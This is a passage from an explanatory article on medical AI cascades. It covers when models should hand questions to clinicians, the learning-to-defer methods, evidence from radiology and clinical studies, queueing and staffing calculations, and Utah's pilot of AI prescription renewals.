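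MedMCQA has enough questions, but a larger set does not help if its answer key contains errors. If 2.9% of the listed answers were wrong, as the physicians estimated for MedQA, a cascade that answered 3,000 questions correctly would be marked wrong on about 87 of them and would almost certainly fail the test.

The 3/n rule, like the guarantee of conformal prediction, fails when the test questions differ from those the cascade will receive. Even 3,000 right answers to exam questions are therefore weak evidence about the error rate on patients' questions.

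### A fair test of a cascade

A test that avoids these problems would take the following steps:

1. Clinicians write new questions after the models' training has ended, some with answer options and some without. Three other clinicians answer each question independently to check the key. Questions on which they disagree stay in the test as a separate group.
2. The designers state the price of an error and the consultation cost, set the thresholds on a different set of questions, and leave them unchanged during the test.
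3. Real clinicians answer every escalated question under normal working conditions, without seeing the key. They see the model's answer only if they would see it in the finished system. The researchers record how long each consultation takes.
4. The same clinicians also answer a random sample of the questions that the cascade kept, mixed in with the escalated ones. This shows whether escalated questions are harder for them and how accurate they would be without the model.
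5. The researchers report the accuracy of the whole system, its coverage, the clinicians' time and the severity of the errors. They compare the cascade with the model alone, the clinicians alone, and a system that escalates the same number of questions at random.
6. The number of questions depends on the error rate that the designers want to demonstrate. At 80% coverage, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 3,750 questions, because only 3,000 of the answers come from the models.

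At $50 an answer, clinicians would cost about $37,500 for the 750 escalated questions and $15,000 for a sample of 300 others. Having three clinicians check the answer key for each question would cost far more, about $560,000. Reviewing only the questions on which the cascade and the key disagree would be cheaper, but it would miss any wrong answers they share. A test for an error rate below 1 in 200 needs only about 750 questions and would cost roughly a fifth as much.

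## What escalation to a clinician adds

The usual argument for escalation is that a clinician will correctly answer questions that are too hard for a model. Whether that happens depends on which questions each gets wrong, which overall accuracy does not measure. A clinician and a model are complementary if each is right on some questions that the other gets wrong.

Suppose a clinician who is right on 850 of 1,000 questions works with two models. On its own, each model would answer 900 correctly. Each escalates the 200 questions it is least sure of, 120 of which it would have answered correctly. Few of the questions model A escalates are hard for the clinician, but half of model B's are.

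| | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, right answers | 900 | 900 |
| Clinician alone, right answers | 850 | 850 |
| Model's right answers on the 800 questions it keeps | 780 | 780 |
| Clinician's right answers on the 200 escalated questions | 180 | 100 |
| Whole cascade, right answers | 960 | 880 |

Escalating to the same clinician increases the number of correct answers by 60 in one cascade and reduces it by 20 in the other. Escalation breaks even when the clinician answers 60% of the escalated questions correctly, which is the model's own score on those questions.

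Complementarity also limits how accurate a cascade can be, because no rule for choosing between two answers helps when both are wrong. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, calculated this limit for the task of detecting animals in wildlife camera photographs from the Serengeti. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the photographs and the AI on 97.2%. Always choosing whichever was right would have given 99.4%, so both were wrong on 0.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1%. Some photographs were hard for both, as some exam questions seem to be for both people and language models.

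### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces the single confidence threshold with an estimate, based on past answers from the model and the clinician, of which of them is likelier to be right on a new question. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer. The system has one output for each possible answer and one more for handing the case to the expert, and the outputs add up to 1. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the cases:

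> loss = −log(output for the right answer) − e × log(output for the expert)

Here e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Training on a case raises the output for the right answer, and also raises the expert's output if the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each option settles at its probability of being right divided by 1 + h, where h is the expert's probability of being right, and the expert's output settles at h/(1 + h). The system follows the largest output, so it hands over a case when h is higher than the probability of the best option.

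For the thyroid question, the large model gave propranolol a probability of 0.74. If that probability is accurate and a clinician has a 90% chance of being right, the outputs are 0.39 for propranolol and 0.47 for the clinician, so the system escalates. If past answers suggest this clinician is right on only 60% of thyroid questions, the outputs are 0.46 for propranolol and 0.38 for the clinician, so the system returns propranolol.

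The loss above treats the expert's time as free, but Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a fee that varies from case to case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the loss for a handover at a fixed β, plus α if the expert is wrong. If α is the loss from an error, L, and β is the consultation cost, c, the best rule is again the threshold h − c/L, with a separate h for each question.

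A simpler method is to estimate the model's and the expert's chances of being right separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn all the cases well. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups, but one that concentrates on the smaller group can leave the larger one to the expert. Developers could likewise focus a small medical model's training on the subjects its clinicians know least.

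In most medical cascades, the designer cannot retrain the language model and can adjust only the rule for handing questions to a clinician. Separate estimates for the model and the clinician are then a reasonable approach, but they require a record of clinicians' answers. MedQA has an answer key but no such record, and a record made by one clinician would describe only that clinician. At three minutes a question, answering the 10,178 training questions would take one clinician about 509 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at $200 an hour.

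### When the second answerer is weaker

*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) found that handing over selected cases can raise accuracy even when the second answerer is worse overall. The second answerer in the experiment was OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, not a clinician. A small model trained on medical text classified each text first, and a logistic regression then decided whether to pass it to GPT-5-nano. The regression used the small model's uncertainty and features of the text, such as its length and whether it contained phrases like "caused by".

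| | Does the sentence report a drug side effect? | What was the outcome of treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 500 | 279 |
| Small model alone | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 83.4% | 96.8% |
| Both, with the learned rule | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Share passed to GPT-5-nano | 7.0% | 16.8% |

On the side-effect task, GPT-5-nano was right on 89% of the sentences it received, or about 31 of 35. Overall, there were five more right answers, so the small model would have been right on about 26 of those sentences. The small model missed side effects described in vague terms. GPT-5-nano caught more of these but also reported side effects that were not there. Passing a random 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano lowered accuracy to 93.8%, so the gain came from the choice of sentences.

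A fixed threshold on the small model's confidence achieved most of that gain without learning when to defer. It reached 95.4% accuracy, only two correct answers fewer than the learned rule. The paper also lists 36 errors for the combined system, but its reported accuracy of 95.8% would leave 21. The treatment-outcome labels came from two other language models that agreed with each other, and an expert checked only 5% of those labels.

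A clinician who scores lower than the model overall can still improve a cascade, provided that the system can identify the questions on which the clinician does better. This matters for medical questions because the best models now outscore most clinicians on MedQA. Kondadadi and Ortega contrast their work with earlier research, which they say assumed that the human expert is always better. However, Mozannar and Sontag's earlier rule compares the expert and the model case by case, and it works even when the expert is worse on average.

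### Evidence from radiology

The best evidence about real clinicians comes from medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that uses only an AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept the AI's reading of an image or send the image to clinicians. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, using past cases with a known diagnosis, and escalates in the range where the clinicians did better. Because cancers are rare in screening, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases do not determine the range.

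On mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC detected as many cancers as the standard procedure, in which two people read each image and a third may settle disagreements. It reduced recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also escalated more images from women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the readers did, although CoDoC had no information about age.

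Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using images from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them but gave no improvement for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on those two systems, because radiologists had too little to add at any level of AI confidence.

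These results rely on readings clinicians had already made, during their normal work or for another study. They show who was right, but not how clinicians behave when they know a machine has passed them a case.

#### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Each read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

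The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. They improved performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. In those uncertain cases, radiologists working without the AI did better than the AI alone. At least for these images, this supports the main premise of a cascade, that cases the AI is uncertain about should go to a clinician, but it also suggests that clinicians should read those cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

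Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both readings came from the same image. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and think disease is unlikely. If the AI then gives a 30% probability of disease, that figure may reflect the same shadow, but the radiologist counts it as further evidence and overestimates the chance of disease.

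The researchers then calculated the best way to divide the cases, assuming each human reading costs $10. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, but their share levels off at 51%, and in most of those they should work without the AI. The AI should still decide the rest, however costly a mistake is, because radiologists would do no better on them. h limits the confidence threshold in the same way.

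*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used data from the same experiment to train a rule with three choices: accept the AI's reading, send the image to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist with the AI's guidance. The rule did better than one without the third choice, and better than making any single choice for every case. So guidance can help on some images even though it did not help on average. CoDoC had already used human readings of real medical images, although Sun and colleagues describe their work as the first learning-to-defer study to do so.

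### From images to questions

CoDoC's method transfers to medical questions more easily than its results do. Before hiring anyone, a designer can test for complementarity by comparing the model's past answers with clinicians' at each level of model confidence, as CoDoC does. If clinicians do no better than the model on the questions where it is least confident, escalation based on that confidence score will not raise accuracy.

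A detailed rule for when to escalate to a clinician is harder to learn for medical questions than for mammograms. A mammography system makes the same kind of decision about every image, and Dvijotham and colleagues had more than 60,000 British cases for training and tuning CoDoC. Medical questions range from drug doses to rare syndromes, so even a large set may contain few that resemble a new one. A rule could group questions by specialty, but a clinician who got 16 of 20 questions right in a specialty could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

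Exam questions could understate what escalation adds in a clinic. The model and the clinician read the same text, so the clinician can add only knowledge or better reasoning. With a real patient, the clinician may also be able to ask questions, do an examination or look up a record. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, and the AI had no access to it.

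How much clinicians add also depends on the age of the AI. The algorithm in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment dates from 2019, and the two tuberculosis systems that gained nothing from CoDoC were the strongest of the five. As models improve, clinicians may be able to help with fewer questions, and a handover rule trained on an old model's mistakes may send them the wrong questions.

### What the clinician sees

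When a cascade escalates a question to a clinician, it can pass on the question alone, add that the model abstained, show the model's answer, or give the model's reasons for and against an answer. Simulations usually ignore these differences and assume that clinicians answer as they would have without a model.

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 80 wildlife photographs that their AI had deferred to humans. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. People were most accurate when told only that the AI had deferred. This may be partly because the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. In a medical cascade, the model's answers to escalated questions may be right much more often, and hiding them would then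 discard useful information.

Telling clinicians that the model abstained can also introduce mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. Each clinician first handled three cases without AI help. For the next six, half saw all the AI's predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to mislead them.

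When the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Hiding the prediction recovered part of this loss. However, clinicians who saw a message in place of the prediction left significantly more patients untreated than they did when working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

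This experiment gave abstention favourable conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real confidence score would miss some wrong predictions and hide many more right ones. The breathing cases also differ from single-answer exam questions, because clinicians saw some predictions for a patient while others were hidden. A cascade that escalates the whole question would not give clinicians such partial hints.

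#### Guidance after a first answer

In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) tested a way to share a language model's reasoning without showing it first. The model used reports of spinal scans to classify whether each part of the spine had certain kinds of narrowing. They gave the 30 classifications with the lowest model confidence, about 5% of the test set, to 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists.

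Participants answered each question before seeing anything from the model. If they agreed with the model, they moved on. If they disagreed, they saw its estimated probability and its best reasons for and against the diagnosis, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong.

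These results may not hold for clinicians, who know more and may respond differently to a model's reasons. The study also cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed, which alone might have prompted participants to reconsider. And when a participant and the model made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. Strong and colleagues warn that clinicians would need training about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

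### Anchoring and time saved

Whether to show the model's answer depends largely on how often the model is right on escalated questions. Suppose a wrong answer from the model lowers clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. If the model is right on half of the escalated questions, showing its answers improves overall accuracy only if a right answer raises clinicians' accuracy by more than 12 points. If the model is right on 76% of them, as in the earlier MedQA example, a gain of about four points is enough.

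Showing clinicians the model's answer might also save time, but that is worth little compared with accuracy. At $200 an hour, one minute of a clinician's time costs $3.33. If an error costs $1,000, saving that minute justifies losing at most a third of a percentage point of accuracy. The saving is also uncertain, since radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions than without them.

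Asking clinicians to answer before seeing the model's answer therefore seems the better default. It adds time only when they disagree with the model, and it gives the designer a record of their independent answers. The system needs that record to learn h, because a clinician who has already seen the model's answer may be repeating it.

Some clinicians also use a model's advice better than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the X-ray experiment using 15 findings instead of the main two. By this measure, 90.1% of decisions were right without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their results gained more. These are correlations, so they do not show that training clinicians to judge their own accuracy would help.

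#### Attention over the years

Clinicians may check a model's output less carefully as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

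That could mean that radiologists had become less attentive, or that they had learned when the AI was reliable. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to rule out a small rise in missed errors. The radiologists also read every scan, whereas clinicians in a cascade see only escalated questions. The study gives reason to monitor how often clinicians overrule a model, though it does not show that clinicians lose skill.

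### Capacity and queues

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions an hour and escalates 10% of them to clinicians, who spend three minutes on each. The 100 escalated questions require 300 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy five clinicians full time.

Five clinicians are not enough in practice because questions arrive unevenly, and time spent waiting during a quiet spell can't be used later when a burst arrives. With no spare time to catch up, the queue tends to keep growing. A sixth clinician provides some slack, but a stricter threshold can quickly use it up.

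| Share escalated | Questions per hour | Full-time clinicians' worth of work | Average wait with six clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 4 | 0.4 minutes |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 1.8 minutes |
| 11% | 110 | 5.5 | 4.7 minutes |
| 12% | 120 | 6 | Keeps growing |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and that the time spent on each has a standard deviation equal to the mean. Reading times in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were close to this, with a mean of 167 seconds and a standard deviation of 156 seconds.

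Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 11% adds only ten questions an hour but more than doubles the wait. At 15%, the six clinicians receive 150 questions an hour but can answer only 120. After an eight-hour shift, 240 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for a clinician.

The extra questions that a stricter threshold escalates benefit least from a clinician. If a clinician is right 90% of the time and the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.89, the model already had at least an 85% chance of answering the newly escalated questions correctly. A clinician improves that chance by at most five percentage points, and the added escalations make everyone else wait longer. A clinic that wants a stricter threshold should therefore plan its staffing first.

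Bondi and colleagues accounted for staffing by choosing the range of scores that gave the highest accuracy while handing over no more than 1% of photographs. Such a cap controls the average workload but not the load from a sudden burst of difficult questions. To handle a burst, the threshold has to fall as the queue grows, as in Saketos and colleagues' policy.

#### Which questions should come first

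If clinicians cannot answer every question and all consultations take equally long, they should start with the questions that have the largest expected saving, (h − p)L. If consultations differ in length, they should start with the questions that have the largest expected saving per minute.

| Question | p | h | Price of error | Expected saving | Minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
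| Rare syndrome | 0.30 | 0.35 | $10,000 | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| Complex drug interaction | 0.80 | 0.90 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| Routine treatment choice | 0.50 | 0.90 | $1,000 | $400 | 2 | $200 |

The question about the rare syndrome should go to the clinician last, even though the model has low confidence and an error would be expensive, because the clinician is hardly more likely than the model to know the answer. The rare syndrome and the drug interaction would each take a clinician ten minutes, which is enough time to answer five routine questions and save $2,000 in total.

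If clinicians will eventually answer every question, the order affects only the harm from waiting. Suppose an urgent question takes ten minutes to answer and each minute of delay does $30 of harm, while a short question takes two minutes and each minute of delay does $10 of harm. Answering the urgent question first delays the short one by ten minutes, which does $100 of harm. Answering the short one first delays the urgent one by two minutes, which does $60 of harm, so the short question should go first. But if delaying the urgent question did more than $50 of harm a minute, as it might with a suspected stroke, the urgent question should go first.

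## Handing over clinical cases

Confidence-based handover has worked well on some clinical tasks and badly on others. Clinical cases differ from exam questions, which normally contain every fact needed to answer them and have one answer marked correct. A patient's record may lack a blood test needed to reach an answer, and two good doctors may choose different treatments. In a conversation, the facts also arrive one at a time.

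### Stopping drugs in older patients

Deprescribing means stopping drugs that may do a patient more harm than good. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find such drugs in the records of emergency patients at a US hospital. All the patients were at least 65 and took five or more medicines. The main test covered 92 patients and 626 drugs.

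GPT-4o first read each patient's medication list and matched the drugs to a set of 81 published criteria for stopping them. It then read the patient's test results, notes and medical history to decide whether the matched criteria applied. Two medical students did the same work, and two emergency physicians settled the 126 disagreements between the students and the model.

The study scored both steps with the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

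> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Accuracy would be misleading because a system that never recommended stopping a drug would be right more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on the matching step but only 0.58 on the recommendations. Its precision there was 0.47, so more than half of its suggestions to stop a drug were wrong.

Matching a drug to a criterion is similar to answering an exam question, because the text contains the answer. But applying the criterion often requires information missing from the record. For example, one criterion advises stopping thiazides, a type of diuretic, in patients with certain abnormal blood salts. GPT-4o had no current salt levels for one patient but recommended stopping a thiazide because of the patient's history of kidney disease.

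Socrates and colleagues then let the model abstain when its confidence was low. They either asked it to state its confidence or sampled five answers and took a vote weighted by each answer's confidence. The table gives the range of F1-scores on the cases it answered as the abstention rate varied.

| Confidence score | Matching drugs to criteria | Recommending whether to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.860–0.863 | 0.58–0.69 |
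| Five samples | 0.85–0.88 | 0.62–0.73 |

Abstention helped most with the recommendations, where the model was weakest, but it did not help enough. If precision and recall were both 0.73, more than a quarter of the suggestions to stop a drug would still be wrong. The sampled confidence in these recommendations never fell below 54.5%, so a threshold of 0.5 would not have escalated any of them.

A system that escalated these cases would also have to choose who receives them. On a trial set of 75 drugs, the two students' agreement about which to stop was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two physicians reached 0.75 in a similar check. The physicians reviewed only the cases on which the model and a student disagreed, so the study counted any mistake the model and the student shared as a right answer.

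### Confidence in a forecast

GPT-5.5 Thinking, a much newer model than GPT-4o (2024), also gave confidence scores that were of little use. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied patients in a Turkish intensive care unit who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. Some of these patients later lose blood supply to part of the brain, typically between days 3 and 14. The model and two intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk of this complication from data up to day 1, then day 3, then day 5. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 developed it.

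The model estimated the probability of the complication and separately rated its confidence in that estimate. Average confidence was about 74 out of 100 for correct predictions and 73 for incorrect ones. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, which was a lower error rate than at lower confidence but far too high for a cascade to return those answers unchecked.

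The probability was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75, close to the specialists' 0.71 to 0.76. It was also more stable when the researchers repeated the same cases in new sessions. Its agreement was 0.97, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.53 for the confidence score.

One reason may be that "confidence" in a forecast can refer to either the risk estimate or the predicted outcome. If a patient's true risk of a complication is 30%, a model can estimate that risk with high confidence, but a prediction that the patient will stay well still has a 30% chance of being wrong. A cascade that forecasts complications should therefore escalate every patient whose probability of harm exceeds a low threshold.

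Ay and colleagues' risk categories show what such a rule might achieve. The model labelled seven of the 60 patients with the complication "low risk" on day 1, three on day 3 and two on day 5. One specialist mislabelled between seven and nine, and the other between 10 and 14. However, the model gave the "low risk" label to only 30.5% of the 141 patients who stayed well, compared with about 53% for the specialists, so about 32 more of these patients would have needed extra monitoring or review. The model missed fewer cases because it was more cautious, rather than better at telling the patients apart.

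The model rated patients as low risk in only 22% of its assessments. If patients with that rating could skip a specialist's review, the system would avoid roughly one review in five. The study also excluded patients who died before day 5, so it provides little evidence about the sickest patients.

### Scarce specialists in Uganda

Confidence worked much better in a system that had learned local practice. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, designed for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reads the notes from a child's visits and proposes a drug or drug combination. At first, many of its errors came from following Western prescribing habits. The system therefore compared its proposals with real prescriptions for 50 patients and added the recurring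 lessons to its own prompt. It revised the prompt 15 times, and the researchers kept the five best versions.

The confidence score is based on agreement among these five versions. Each version lists three options, worth 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 in order of preference. If all five versions count equally, and three rank carbamazepine first and two rank it second, its score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.55. If all five rank it first, its score is 0.85. By the printed formula, a higher score is possible only if a version lists the same drugs more than once, in which case the software adds the values.

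The researchers tested the system on other patients from the same group (cohort A) and on a second, independently collected group (cohort B). An answer counted as right if it exactly matched the drugs the treating doctor had prescribed.

| Answers returned | Cohort A: right | Cohort A: coverage | Cohort B: right | Cohort B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.95 | 97% | 14% | 99% | 18% |
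| Score of at least 0.90 | 94% | 33% | 96% | 40% |
| Score of at least 0.85 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| All | 70% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, even in a group of patients the system had not learned from. Of the half of its answers in which the system was most confident, 90% were right in cohort A and 95% in cohort B. This implies that only about half of the remaining answers were right, so escalation would have sent specialists the cases the system was most likely to get wrong.

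Answers close to the threshold can be less accurate than these averages. In cohort A, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 23% of all cases and reduces overall accuracy from 94% to 86%, so the added answers are right only about 75% of the time. If a specialist costs $50 per case and is always right, returning those answers makes sense only if an error costs less than about $200.

The specialist in this study is also hypothetical. The prescriptions came from specialist neurologists at referral centres, so escalating a case to a specialist would count as correct by definition, as it does when an exam's answer key is used in place of a clinician's answers. A prescription also depends on which drugs are in stock and what the family can afford, so matching it does not prove that the treatment was best.

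High confidence may mostly identify simple cases. In cohort B, the system's three suggestions included the prescribed treatment at 87% to 95% of visits where the doctor chose one drug, but at only 40% to 70% where the doctor chose a combination. Rajesh and colleagues also point out that they examined thresholds after the fact, whereas a clinic would have to set its threshold in advance. They want a clinician to oversee every recommendation, so the score would determine only which patients also need a specialist.

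### When to answer during a conversation

In a conversation, a system has to decide after each exchange whether it has enough information to make a diagnosis. Waiting can delay treatment, but an early diagnosis is more likely to be wrong. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, studied this problem in emergency calls and in interviews between doctors and patients. Their model follows the conversation but cannot ask questions, whereas the models in Yang and Wu's test can. In the paper, "defer" means to wait, not to hand the case to someone else.

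A fixed confidence threshold does badly on emergency calls. Two of the systems tested gave a diagnosis as soon as their confidence passed 0.5. These first diagnoses were correct only 51% and 54% of the time, compared with about 75% for diagnoses based on the whole call.

A calibrated score could produce this result. On an exam, the answers that pass a threshold of 0.5 include many with scores of 0.8 or 0.95, so their average accuracy is well above 50%. In a conversation, confidence often rises gradually, and the system answers as soon as its score passes 0.5, when it has little more than an even chance of being right. A designer who wants 90% of first diagnoses to be right therefore needs a threshold close to 0.90. On the interviews, the same two systems' first diagnoses were right only 30% and 41% of the time, so their scores were probably also too high.

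Answering early also means answering without information that is about to arrive. Waiting for it, like retrieving the missing scan in the thyroid example, is worthwhile if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from the delay. The usual threshold, h − c/L, doesn't account for waiting because it compares answering only with consulting a clinician.

#### Learning when to commit

It is hard to train a model to time its answer because the training conversations are labelled only with the final diagnosis, not with the moment it became clear. Ge and colleagues estimate that moment as follows:

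1. They rule out the opening of the conversation, such as the introductions and the patient's main complaint, where even a right diagnosis would be largely a guess.
2. A diagnosis model gives eight answers after every second utterance. The estimated moment is the earliest point from which at least six of the eight answers are right at every later step.
3. They retrain the diagnosis model on the conversations from that point onward and repeat the estimate, as long as the point moves earlier without loss of accuracy.
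4. They train a final model to wait before the estimated moment and give the diagnosis after it.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final model for a prompt diagnosis, for getting the first one right, and for sticking to a right diagnosis.

The paper does not state a confidence threshold, but its rewards imply one. At the very end of a conversation, a correct first diagnosis earns a total of 0 points, a wrong one −5.5 and no diagnosis −3.5. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is correct, guessing has a better expected score than giving no diagnosis when 5.5 × (1 − p) is less than 3.5, which means p is above about 0.36. That threshold may suit a suggestion that an ambulance crew can ignore, but it is far too low for a system that acts on its own diagnosis.

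The final model was a version of Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters. On 60 simulated emergency calls, its first diagnosis was right 77% of the time and came on average 22% of the way through the call. Claude Opus 5 was right 83% of the time without special training. On 69 interviews, the figures were only 51% and 54%.

A clinician certified as an emergency medical technician worked through the same 60 calls in the same way.

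| Right diagnoses out of 60 | Model | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 45 | 41 |
| After 30% of the call | 42 | 37 |
| After the whole call | 48 | 54 |

With one clinician and 60 calls, the early differences could easily be due to chance. But if the pattern is real, h − p changes during a call, and the clinician's advantage appears only once most of the facts are known. The clinician later reviewed the model's predictions with the right answers visible and rated them helpful in 35 calls, neutral in five and harmful in 20. Of the 25 calls not rated helpful, 11 involved a wrong diagnosis. In the other 14, the problem was poor timing, no diagnosis or a change of diagnosis.

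### A virtual clinic where doctors see everyone

Services that treat real patients have been more cautious. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group with K Health, a technology company. A chat program asks each patient about 25 questions in five minutes. The AI then gives a doctor suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. It combines several more specialised models with rules from medical guidelines, rather than using a large language model.

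The AI abstains from most of its recommendations when it estimates an intermediate probability that the patient needs an emergency department. It then suggests only that the doctor consider sending the patient there. Every patient has a video visit whatever the AI recommends, and the doctor makes the final decisions. The clinic therefore does not escalate cases selectively, and low confidence changes only what the doctor can see.

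The study covered 461 visits in the summer of 2024, for symptoms on which the AI had done well before. Expert physicians rated both sets of decisions:

| | AI recommendations | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while doctors were better at adapting to what patients told them during the visit. The difference in potentially harmful decisions could be due to chance. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and employed people who did the ratings. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, so nobody knows how often they read them.

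The study also excluded the visits that matter most to a cascade, those in which the AI withheld its recommendations (133 of the 639 visits with complete records, or 21%). The researchers therefore could not check whether the AI would have done worse on those visits or whether doctors did better. They could have recorded the hidden recommendations and had experts rate them too. Withholding recommendations may also cause harm, since some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment left more patients untreated when the AI abstained.

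### Utah's prescription renewals

The US state of Utah has agreed to move gradually from complete review to selective escalation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

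A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It escalates the request to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case is too complex or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. These are mostly fixed rules, and the agreement does not mention a threshold on the model's confidence.

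| Stage of the Utah pilot | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | A doctor reviews every renewal | No separate review |
| Next 1,000 patients | A doctor sees only escalated requests | Doctors review every decision |
| Later patients | A doctor sees only escalated requests | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients who are harmed can still sue the company. The state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. At the later stages, the named prescriber may therefore never have seen the request.

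After about three months, the pilot was still at the first stage. In an undated update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic assessed the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

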